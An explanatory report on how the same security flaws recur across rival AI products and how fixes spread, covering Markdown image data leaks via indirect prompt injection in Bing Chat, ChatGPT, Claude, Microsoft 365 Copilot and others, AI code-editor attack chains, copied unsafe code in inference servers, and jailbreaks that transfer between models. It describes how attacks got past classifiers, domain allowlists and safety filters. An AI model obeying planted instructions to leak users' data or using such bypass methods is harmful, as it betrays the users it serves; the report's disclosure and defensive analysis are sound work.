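# Sharing recurring vulnerability patterns among competing AI developers

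## What it means for a flaw to recur, and how a fix could spread

Competing AI companies often ship products with the same kind of security flaw, and each company fixes it on its own schedule. Sharing vulnerability patterns means telling other developers how such a flaw works, where to look for it, and what stops it, so that they can fix their own products before an attacker finds the flaw.

On 8 April 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft that its chatbot, Bing Chat, could leak a user's data to an attacker. According to *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the attacker only had to place text on a web page, for example in a comment or an advertisement. When a user opened the page and talked to Bing Chat, the chatbot read the text and followed the instructions in it. It collected private details from the page and the conversation, then added an image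 to its reply whose web address contained those details. The user's browser automatically fetched the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server. On 15 June, Microsoft told Rehberger that it had a fix in place. As far as he could see, Bing Chat now loaded images only from a few trusted domains.

Four weeks later he reported the same leak in Claude, the chatbot of Microsoft's rival Anthropic. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (2023), Anthropic closed it within two weeks with a different fix, which required the user to click "Show Image" before anything loaded. Anthropic heard about the problem from the same outsider who had told Microsoft three months earlier.

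Security people call this a Markdown image leak, after Markdown, the plain-text notation in which chatbots write their formatting.

### Vulnerability, weakness, technique, incident, jailbreak

Several terms could describe what went wrong in Bing Chat, but they mean different things. Most of the channels companies might use to share lessons cover only some of the problems these terms describe.

A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the international system that gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Rehberger could describe the flaws in Bing Chat and Claude in nearly the same words, but they were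 separate vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's repair of Bing Chat did not protect Claude's users.

A weakness is the type of mistake underlying a vulnerability, regardless of the product. The non-profit MITRE runs a catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and MITRE's *About CWE* describes a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. One entry, which fits the image leak well, covers products that use a generative AI component but don't adequately check its output against their own security or privacy policies. A recurring flaw is one type of mistake that appears as separate vulnerabilities in several developers' products.

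An attack technique is what the attacker does, and MITRE lists techniques in a separate catalogue called ATLAS. The Bing Chat attack combines two of these techniques. It begins with prompt injection, in which an AI system obeys instructions in text it reads as data. MITRE's *Indirect* entry covers cases where that text comes through a website or database. The attack ends with the image that carries data out, which MITRE lists under *LLM Response Rendering*.

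An incident is an event. Rehberger's demonstration, with a secret he had planted himself, hurt nobody. Had a criminal planted the comment and collected strangers' passwords, that would have been an incident. Where exactly the line runs depends on who is asking: the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) notes that the definition varies with the regulatory context, and that near-misses often fall below the threshold for a formal report. (The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

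A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The person typing is usually the attacker, whereas in the Bing Chat leak the person typing was the victim. If a user had talked Bing Chat into explaining how to make a weapon, that would have been a jailbreak, with no planted text or stolen data. People disagree about whether it would also have been a vulnerability. The Forum files jailbreaks under vulnerabilities and weaknesses. The CVE definition also covers behaviour that violates a "security policy", but leaves open whether a developer's content rules count as one. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, which includes biased output as well as security problems.

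### Why rivals end up with the same flaw

Often a flaw recurs because the products have the same design. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, the software developer Simon Willison writes that a chat interface is vulnerable to the image leak if it sees both private and untrusted data and can display Markdown images. Developers can therefore introduce the same flaw without copying one another. Over six months, the researcher Ari Marzouk found some 30 flaws in AI-assisted code editors, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. He told The Hacker News (2025) that several of his attack chains worked on every such editor he tested. He says the makers didn't consider the underlying editor when they thought about security, because its features had been there for years and seemed safe.

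A design flaw calls for a rule in the product. The fix for the image leak is a rendering rule, which controls what images the interface may load and when, and it requires no change to the model. But each company has to write its own rule because each interface is different.

Other flaws spread when developers copy code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one such flaw through several companies' inference servers, which run trained models and answer requests to them. In 2024 the firm's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack accepted data from the network without checking who had sent it, then unpacked it with pickle, a Python tool that can execute code hidden in the data. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format that October. The researchers then found nearly identical patterns in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with the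 comment "Adapted from vLLM".

The standard way to fix shared code is to update the library. The maintainers correct it once, and everyone who uses it installs the new version. This can fail, as with ShadowMQ, because a project that has pasted in a file receives no updates to it. Somebody has to find each copy and repair it by hand. vLLM and NVIDIA repaired theirs in May 2025 and Modular in June. When Oligo published its account that November, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had none.

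The third source is the model itself. According to *CWE-1427*, the entry on prompt injection in MITRE's catalogue, developers design language models to treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often has no way to tell a malicious one from the rest. Competing models presumably share this weakness because their makers train them in similar ways on similar text. There is no faulty line of code to correct. MITRE suggests, among other measures, training the model on examples in which it ignores malicious input and adding a separate filter to check its output. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, MITRE also advises developers to run each test several times, and to test again whenever the model changes. Cattell and colleagues add that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A developer can show that an attack now works less often, but showing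 that it no longer works at all is much harder.

The Bing Chat leak had two of these causes. The model followed instructions in a stranger's text, which is learned behaviour, and the interface loaded the stranger's image, which is design. The fix that Rehberger could observe dealt with the image. That was the sensible place to fix the leak, but the model's tendency to follow such instructions remains a risk in the next product that has a way to send data out. Even within one company, a fix doesn't necessarily reach the next product. In May 2026 Willison described Microsoft's Copilot Cowork leaking files through images again, this time in messages that the agent sent to the user's own inbox.

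### From discovery to repair

For a fix to get from one developer to another, roughly seven things have to happen.

1. Discovery: somebody finds the flaw in one product.
2. Recognition: somebody sees that it is a type of flaw and not a one-off. Oligo's researchers could have stopped when Meta patched Llama Stack. They suspected that the problem wasn't isolated, and went looking.
3. Naming: the type gets a label and a description that other people can search for and cite.
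4. Transmission: the description reaches people at another developer who are able to act on it.
5. Translation: that developer works out what the flaw would look like in its own product. This is harder than it sounds. When Rehberger tested Google's chatbot Bard in September 2023, Bard already limited images to approved domains, much as Bing Chat did after its repair. But Google's list took in domains on which anyone could run a small script, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, and the data could leave that way.
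6. Repair: the developer changes the product.
7. Checking: somebody tests whether the repair holds, and holds everywhere. When OpenAI first acted against the image leak in ChatGPT, in December 2023, the change covered only the web version. The iPhone app remained open, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023), and even on the web some images from arbitrary domains still loaded.

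Outside researchers cover more of this route than anyone else. Rehberger found the leak, recognized it as a type of flaw, took it to one company after another and tested the repairs. Public catalogues such as CWE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists (rankings of the main risks in language-model and agent applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) name a type of flaw and give some general advice, but readers have to work out how it applies to their own systems. A CVE record mainly helps spread information about a flaw, and is in effect written for the customers of one product. A rival learns something from it only if one of its engineers asks whether their own product could have the same flaw.

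Private exchange is another form of transmission, and it can happen before anything is public. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety-relevant information, including jailbreaks, which they may use to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Other industries have membership bodies for this kind of exchange, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Lessons can also spread through government, but a formal incident report typically goes one way, from the company to the authority, so a competitor benefits only if the authority passes the lesson on. With any of these channels, the repair is still up to the developer that receives the information.

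Antitrust law and secrecy, the usual explanations for slow repair, apply at different points on this route. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on or exchange, so it would affect transmission, mainly when companies talk privately with each other. It has little effect on a researcher who reports to each company separately. The Forum evidently took the antitrust risk seriously, since it built legal arrangements for compliance into its scheme. Secrecy causes problems before and after transmission. If a company repairs a flaw without disclosing it, nobody outside can recognise or name the type from that case, and if it hides how the repair works, nobody outside can check the repair properly.

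Weak incentives could keep a company from sharing a flaw or from fixing one it has been told about. A company that has repaired its own product gains little when a rival does the same, and the Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A company that receives a report may also decline to act on it. Rehberger reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI in early April 2023, about when he reported Bing Chat's to Microsoft. OpenAI decided not to fix it, and about eight months passed before its first mitigation. Antitrust law and secrecy don't explain that delay, because OpenAI already had the report.

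### Coordinated disclosure and the silent repair

Rehberger's reports to Microsoft and Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, a convention the software industry has developed over about 30 years. The finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and publishes afterwards. The CVE Program doesn't impose a policy, but it lists common elements, including an embargo while the vendor works on a fix and an agreed publication date. The finder has leverage because they can publish even if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw. Rehberger reported an image leak in Google's NotebookLM on 4 December 2023 and, as he writes in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024), published after 132 days without a fix. Google had fixed it by 19 April, within days of publication.

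This arrangement suits a flaw in one product. When a flaw recurs, the embargo that protects one company's customers also keeps other affected companies from learning of it, unless the finder tells them too. Otherwise, they learn of the flaw on the same day as their attackers, when the finder publishes it. Telling every affected company at once would solve this, but the finder would have to know which companies are affected, and a flaw in a shared design may be in products the finder has never examined.

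A fix may also never be published. A company that sells software for customers to install can't easily hide a repair, because it has to ask them to update and anyone can compare the old version with the new. Most chatbots, though, are hosted services that run on the developer's machines. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) notes that a fix to a hosted service reaches every user at once and usually requires nothing of them. But users can't see which version they are talking to, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and after the repair nobody can reproduce the problem. Even the person who reported a flaw may not learn how the company fixed it. Google confirmed that it had closed the Bard leak, but Embrace The Red could only guess at the method, since the list of approved domains hadn't changed and images still appeared. Rivals therefore didn't have the information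 they needed to copy the repair.

According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud providers for years did not disclose vulnerabilities they had repaired unless customers needed to act. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. Rehberger rated leaks like the one in Bing Chat "High" on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale. That is one band below "Critical", so it isn't clear that the new policy would have led Microsoft to disclose the Bing Chat repair.

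## The same product flaws in rival AI tools

Rehberger published his account of the Bing Chat leak after Microsoft had fixed it, so from 2023 any developer could read how it worked and how Microsoft seemed to have stopped it. Researchers were still finding the same leak in 2026, including in Microsoft's own products. Other flaws have recurred similarly, notably in AI code editors and software that runs models on servers.

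### How the image leak works, and what stops it

A chatbot replies in text, so to show a picture, the model writes a short piece of Markdown containing the picture's web address, and the chat interface tells the browser to load the image. In the Bing Chat leak, planted instructions made the model add private text to the end of that address, so the browser sent that text to the attacker's server when it requested the image. Instructions hidden in an email or a source code comment can do the same.

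The server doesn't need to hold a real picture. If it returns one transparent pixel, the user sees nothing odd.

Blocking the attacker's domain prevents the leak because the browser never contacts the attacker's server. Checking the returned image would be too late, since the private text leaves with the request. A website can block domains with a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where it may load content from for that site. Embrace The Red reported that, after the repair, Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four addresses, all belonging to Bing. If the model wrote a password into an image address on any other domain, the browser would refuse to send the request.

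This defence assumes that an attacker can't receive data through any of the permitted domains. As later cases showed, that is hard to guarantee.

Some developers chose other rules. Microsoft apparently fixed its Azure AI Playground by inserting a space into the Markdown so that the interface no longer recognised an image, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. When Anthropic later built a feature that lets Claude fetch web pages, it allowed only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, and none that Claude had composed. Willison (2025) considered this the most useful of the feature's protections, because the usual attack needs the model to build a new address containing the stolen data. In 2026 he reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a hole in that design too.

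### Repairs that did not hold

By January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, had several safeguards against this kind of leak. That month researchers at the firm Aim Security got past all of them with a single email, in an attack they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how each safeguard failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers worded the email as a request to the employee receiving it, and the classifier let it through.
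- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies. It recognised the usual Markdown notation but missed a rarer one, in which the address stands separately at the end of the text. Images in the rarer notation got through as well.
- A Content Security Policy blocked images from unapproved domains. One approved domain belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

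The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April, finished in May and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That seems too strong, because Rehberger's 2023 Bing Chat demonstration also worked on a live product without the user clicking anything.

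Several other products have leaked data through permitted domains. Google Bard's list had the same weakness in 2023, as described in the previous section. Willison (2024) noted that the writing platform Writer allowed images from Amazon's CloudFront, a hosting service open to any paying customer. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce assistant still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and, in a demonstration, received customer data there. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce began enforcing a new list of trusted addresses six weeks after Noma reported the flaw.

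Microsoft 365 Copilot then leaked data through an approved Microsoft domain a second time. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when the user clicked a link that opened Copilot's search page and contained the attacker's instructions. Bing's image search was on the approved list and fetched pictures from any address a visitor supplied, so it carried the data out, much as Teams had in EchoLeak. The attack also relied on Copilot neutralising dangerous code in its replies only after it had finished writing them. The browser displayed each reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the clean-up ran.

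More than a year earlier, a researcher at another firm had described nearly the same timing problem in the coding assistant GitLab Duo. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* explains that Duo also turned its replies into web content line by line, before their full structure was available. That account was public in May 2025, but Copilot still had a similar flaw. It is unknown whether anyone on Microsoft's Copilot team had read it.

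When attackers can't freely compose an image address, they can instead prepare a separate one for each character. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking each image address before ChatGPT displayed it. Rehberger tried giving every letter and digit its own address, and nine of the 36 passed the check, enough to leak short pieces of text slowly. In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security used a similar method against GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub loaded outside images only through its own relay, and only from addresses it had signed in advance. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how the researcher obtained a signed address for each character and got Copilot to display the images in an order that spelled out the secret. GitHub responded by turning images off in Copilot Chat.

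Sometimes the developer writes the right rule but does not apply it everywhere it is needed. Anthropic fixed a leak of this type in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024, and the researcher who reported it, quoted by Willison, warned that mobile apps often have the problem too. The security firm PromptArmor found the same type of leak in the page where OpenAI's business customers review their chatbots' logs. It occurred when a developer opened the conversation. A rule for the user's browser also does not block requests that come from somewhere else. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which the agent itself visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so neither the browser nor the company's own monitoring would necessarily detect the request.

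Google's coding assistant, Colab AI, relied on hidden instructions telling the model not to display images. Rehberger easily got around them because a model treats such instructions as more text, which competes with the attacker's, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024).

### Who fixed it, and when

The table lists the cases with the most complete dates. "By" before a date means that the vendor or finder confirmed the fix that day, or that the finder published that day and described the flaw as fixed. OpenAI's first response comes from Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. The entry for HuggingChat, a chat app from the AI company Hugging Face, comes from PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*.

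| Product | Reported | Fixed | Vendor's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | Allowed images only from a few trusted domains | Embrace The Red |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | Partly, December 2023 | "Won't fix", then a check on image addresses | Embrace The Red |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | Showed images only after a click | Embrace The Red |
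| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | Broke the image notation | Embrace The Red |
| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | Confirmed a fix without giving details | Embrace The Red |
| Writer | 29 November 2023 | By 18 December 2023 | Said at first that it was not a security issue | Willison |
| Google NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | Confirmed the flaw, fixed it after publication | Embrace The Red |
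| GitHub Copilot Chat (editor extension) | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | Already knew of the flaw; stopped displaying images | Embrace The Red |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | May 2025 | Rated it critical and repaired it on its servers | Reddy and Gujral |
| GitLab Duo | 12 February 2025 | By 22 May 2025 | Blocked images from outside GitLab | Legit Security |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (website) | Found June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | Turned images off | Legit Security |
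| Salesforce Agentforce | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | Enforced a list of trusted addresses | ThaiCERT |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | No fix when the finder went public | "Intended behavior" | Willison |
| HuggingChat | 1 December 2025 | No fix at publication | No reply | PromptArmor |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Date not published | By 15 June 2026 | Rated it critical and repaired it | Varonis |

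The industry doesn't seem to be getting faster. Anthropic needed 14 days in 2023, while Microsoft needed 68 days for Bing Chat that same year and about four months for EchoLeak in 2025. The comparison is rough because the later attacks were more complicated. Still, a company that had learned from the 2023 cases would have built the rule in from the start, and HuggingChat and Antigravity evidently lacked it.

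The same leak also recurs in different products from one company. Rehberger reported it in Azure AI Playground 39 days after Microsoft had told him that Bing Chat was fixed. At Google, researchers found it in Bard, Colab AI, NotebookLM, Antigravity, Google AI Studio and the Vertex AI studio (Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*). Rehberger remarked in the Colab case that Google had triaged, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently. Antitrust law and rivalry can't explain why teams at the same company don't learn from each other's flaws.

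Several vendors first said there was nothing to fix. Writer argued that real customer accounts couldn't access any website. It seems to have misunderstood the attack, and the leak was gone within three weeks of the report. A researcher who reported the image leak in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, said Google had flagged it as "intended behavior". But according to Willison, Google's page for bug hunters listed data leaks through prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix and would not pay a reward for. Microsoft had rated EchoLeak critical, but when the security firm Checkmarx reported an automatic leak in Copilot Chat, Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability. Checkmarx contrasted this with Google's Gemini, which blocks images from outside addresses.

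The vendors' position has some merit, because an AI coding tool has to read files and often has to use the internet, and a user who opens a stranger's project is taking a risk. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub Copilot Chat's maker gave roughly this answer about another prompt injection, saying it wasn't a security issue because the user decides whether to trust a folder. But the user has no real basis for that decision when an attacker hides instructions in tiny or invisible text. OpenAI and Writer both changed their minds about the image leak, where the vendors' argument is particularly weak because a chatbot loses little by not loading pictures from strangers' servers.

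### Code editors with the same blind spot

Marzouk published his findings on AI code editors in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster, a play on IDE (integrated development environment), the program in which developers write and run code. The 30 or so flaws affected more than ten products, including every one he tested. Twenty-four of the flaws had received CVE numbers.

His attack chain has three parts. First, a prompt injection in the project or on the web takes control of the AI agent that reads it. The agent then uses a tool that doesn't require the user's approval, typically one that reads or writes project files. Finally, the changed file triggers an ordinary editor feature that does what the agent couldn't do directly.

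For example, an editor may check a data file against a description of its format, which it downloads from a web address named in the file. If the agent writes private text into that address, the editor sends the text out when it requests the description, just as in the image leak. Editors also keep settings in files, and some settings name a program for the editor to run. An agent that can change these settings can make the editor run a program the attacker chose, even if the agent needs permission to run programs itself.

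The features were reasonably safe when only people edited those files, because a developer who told the editor to run a harmful program was attacking their own computer. But an agent may be making the edit for a stranger, which the designers of these features never had to consider. Writing a file didn't look dangerous, so the makers of AI editors put most of their protection around actions that did, such as running a command. Many of them also built their products on Microsoft's editor VS Code or as extensions to it, so they started with the same features and assumptions about who used them.

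A warning from a rival should be most useful for this sort of flaw. Once a company knows that an agent can reach the outside world through the editor's settings, it can check its own settings for the same flaw. The warning doesn't have to include an exploit for the rival's product.

Rehberger had already shown how widely older attacks still worked. In August 2025 he published a daily report on prompt injection and related flaws in AI tools, in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. For the seventeenth report, on the coding agent Amp Code, he reused an old demonstration of his, which "happened to just work", as he writes in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. The twenty-seventh covered Cline, a coding agent with more than two million downloads. Cline could leak passwords and keys from a developer's files through an image without the user's approval,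 and it was still vulnerable when Embrace The Red's *Cline* appeared.

Another firm, VerSprite, found the image leak in Continue, an AI extension for VS Code, and Continue's makers released a fix, according to VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*. The maker of CodeGPT, a similar extension, took no action on the prompt injection described in VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak*.

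### Flaws that came with the code

ShadowMQ, the unsafe message handling that Oligo Security found in several companies' inference servers, is a more direct kind of inheritance. Oligo found thousands of servers on the public internet that accepted unencrypted messages through the same messaging library. Some were clearly in commercial use, but Oligo didn't say how many of the servers had the flaw.

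The companies fixed the flaw in different ways, according to Oligo Security. Modular, like Meta, switched to a message format that carries only data and can't run code. NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on incoming messages. vLLM made a newer engine the default in place of the vulnerable one, which left projects that had copied its old code with no corrected version of the file to copy. SGLang was one of those projects, and its page lists xAI, NVIDIA, Oracle Cloud and Google Cloud among its adopters.

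Meta's flaw had a CVE number in 2024, so it was public about seven months before vLLM and NVIDIA fixed theirs. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3. An engineer at another company who saw only the lower score might reasonably have not looked into it further.

Oligo blames code reuse for the whole pattern, but its evidence is stronger for some products than for others. SGLang's file lists vLLM as its source, and Oligo says Modular borrowed from both. For Meta and NVIDIA, it reports only nearly identical patterns. Those could come from copying, but programmers could also have introduced the flaw independently, because the messaging library offers a convenient function that unpacks messages in the unsafe way, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions. Tracing copies would find the flaw in SGLang, but a warning about the function would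 also reach programmers who used it without copying anyone's code.

Google based its Antigravity editor on code licensed from a rival, Windsurf, for some $2.4 billion, and inherited flaws with it. Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025, before the deal. When Google released Antigravity that November, he found that they were still there, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. He described five flaws, including ways to steal data and run commands on the user's computer. As an outsider, he couldn't tell why Google had shipped them. Perhaps Windsurf never passed on the reports, or perhaps Google had them and decided to release anyway.

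Google did fix some problems reported later. According to *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026), the security firm Lumia reported three more in Antigravity and waited to publish until Google had dealt with them, but two others remained because Google did not think they crossed a security boundary.

### How much the repetition proves

Marzouk chose which tools to test, so "every tested tool was vulnerable" is not a claim about the whole market. Researchers pick products where they expect to succeed, and they rarely write about failed attacks. Similarly, Oligo named the inference servers that contained the unsafe pattern but did not say how many it had scanned.

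Finding all ten products vulnerable doesn't rule out that a quarter of the market is safe, even if the ten had been chosen at random. If 26% of AI code editors were safe, a random sample of ten from a large market would still contain only vulnerable ones about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

The count of flaws needs similar care. If one attack chain works on ten editors, the total rises by ten even though the researcher had only one idea. On the other hand, published cases leave out flaws that companies fixed quietly or that nobody has found.

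None of this casts much doubt on the basic claim that rivals ship the same flaws, because a list of examples is enough to support it. If the attack Marzouk describes uses a feature that many editors share, there is also good reason to expect it to work on an untested editor with that feature. His sample included popular products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so the result matters to many users even if some smaller editor is safe.

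The case for sharing depends more on how the repeats came about. Sometimes people discover the same flaw independently. In December 2024 the security firm Tenable reported a way around OpenAI's image check, and learned only afterwards that Rehberger had presented similar work at a conference. The original ChatGPT leak may be another example. Rehberger reported it on 9 April 2023, and five days later Willison wrote about another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, describing the same leak. If two people can find a flaw within a week or so of each other, an attacker can probably find it too, and a company gains little protection by keeping it from its rivals.

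Most of the image leaks were found by trying a known attack on a new target. Rehberger called the GitHub Copilot Chat leak very similar to Bing Chat's, and the same Legit Security researcher who attacked GitLab Duo went on to attack GitHub. Such cases are poor evidence of how easily someone who didn't know the attack would find the flaw. They do show that publicly describing a flaw in one product often doesn't get it fixed in others. When Rehberger reported the Copilot Chat bug in early 2024, GitHub told him it was already tracking the bug internally, but it didn't confirm a fix until three months later.

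A new feature can also bring back an old flaw. When Rehberger reported the Colab AI leak in 2023, the attack worked only if the user pasted in malicious text, so he considered it minor. He reported it anyway because he expected Google to start feeding whole notebooks to the model, which it later did. The fix for leaks through images still worked, but an attacker could now hide instructions in a notebook that made the model offer a link, and clicking the link sent out data. In August 2024, he got Google AI Studio to leak data through images again, despite an earlier fix. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* does not establish whether an update had undone that fix or this route had always existed. Google's security team gave him no date for a new fix, so he wrote publicly to a Google employee, and Google closed the leak within 24 hours.

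## Jailbreaks that work across models, and safeguards that did not spread

Rival AI products can be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as well as the same software flaws. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard told Axios that a prompt it had used to get graphic sexual and violent images out of ChatGPT also worked on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard said it can take several attempts. In August, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) described a new technique that got past the safeguards of Grok and Google's Gemini by encrypting the malicious instructions.

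The harm from a jailbreak comes from the answer itself, so blocking images doesn't help. A developer has to train the model to refuse, or use another safeguard to catch the request or the answer. An attacker who fails against one company's safeguards can try another's.

### Why one jailbreak works on several models

The best-known early demonstration is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They started with open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. A program repeatedly altered a string of text and kept the changes that made the models more likely to agree to a harmful request. The resulting strings looked like gibberish, and they also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, much less often, Claude. One of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the strings worked best on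 OpenAI's models.

This kind of transfer has since weakened but not disappeared. According to the notes for Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, thinks it weakened because companies' training methods have diverged. In September 2026, a guest on CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that also worked on leading commercial ones.

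Attacks written in ordinary language also transfer between models. In 2025 the security firm HiddenLayer found one technique that worked on nearly every major model, Tangermann reported in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*. As with prompt injection, one cause is probably that the models are trained on similar text. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective jailbreaks involve no technical trick and are more like conning a gullible person, for example by claiming to be a licensed expert.

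Developers also use similar safety training. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, but they can't cover every form a request might take. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, point out that an attacker can encode a request or turn it into an image, which puts it in a form the model has seen less often in safety training. The same disguise can defeat a filter that screens text before it reaches the model, because the filter doesn't recognise the encoded words but the model reads them easily. If two companies' filters have this gap, the same disguise gets past both.

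Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Qoder’s Cyber Safeguards*, attacked the coding tool Qoder while it ran on Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models, which come from four Chinese developers. They presented each malicious request as follow-up work on an existing project. Depending on the model, this succeeded on 27 to 30 of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the weakness may lie in Qoder, which was the same in every test, but none of the four models made up for it.

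### Four companies' models under the same attacks

Until mid-2026 it was hard to tell which companies had better safeguards. Each company tested its safeguards in its own way, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there was no agreed method of comparing them. In July, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies and published a ranking, the AI Security Leaderboard.

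Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse for one harmful request after another, whereas a single bad answer may be luck. They called an attack universal if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks). Each domain had 72 requests, of which half were technical questions that gave no motive and half openly stated a harmful purpose.

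The researchers collected 67 techniques to build the attacks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted published prompts instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. The mechanism behind a prompt, rather than its exact wording, carries over to a new model. A company that warns a rival about a jailbreak should therefore explain why it works, since the rival gains little from blocking one particular prompt.

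The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI's program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on half of these were tested on the full set of 72.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
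|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, and nearly half were universal against Gemini. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack.

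An AI model scored the answers, and the researchers checked 600 of its verdicts by hand. The model had missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 2% of the other answers, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. The settings differed slightly between models. In the first round, for instance, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used less reasoning than they could have. That should have made them easier to jailbreak, so it doesn't explain why they did better.

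The costs were calculated in two ways. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok, divided by the number that worked. That calculation is impossible for a model with no successful attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, though, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would work, so the researchers estimated the cost of finding a working attack at that rate.

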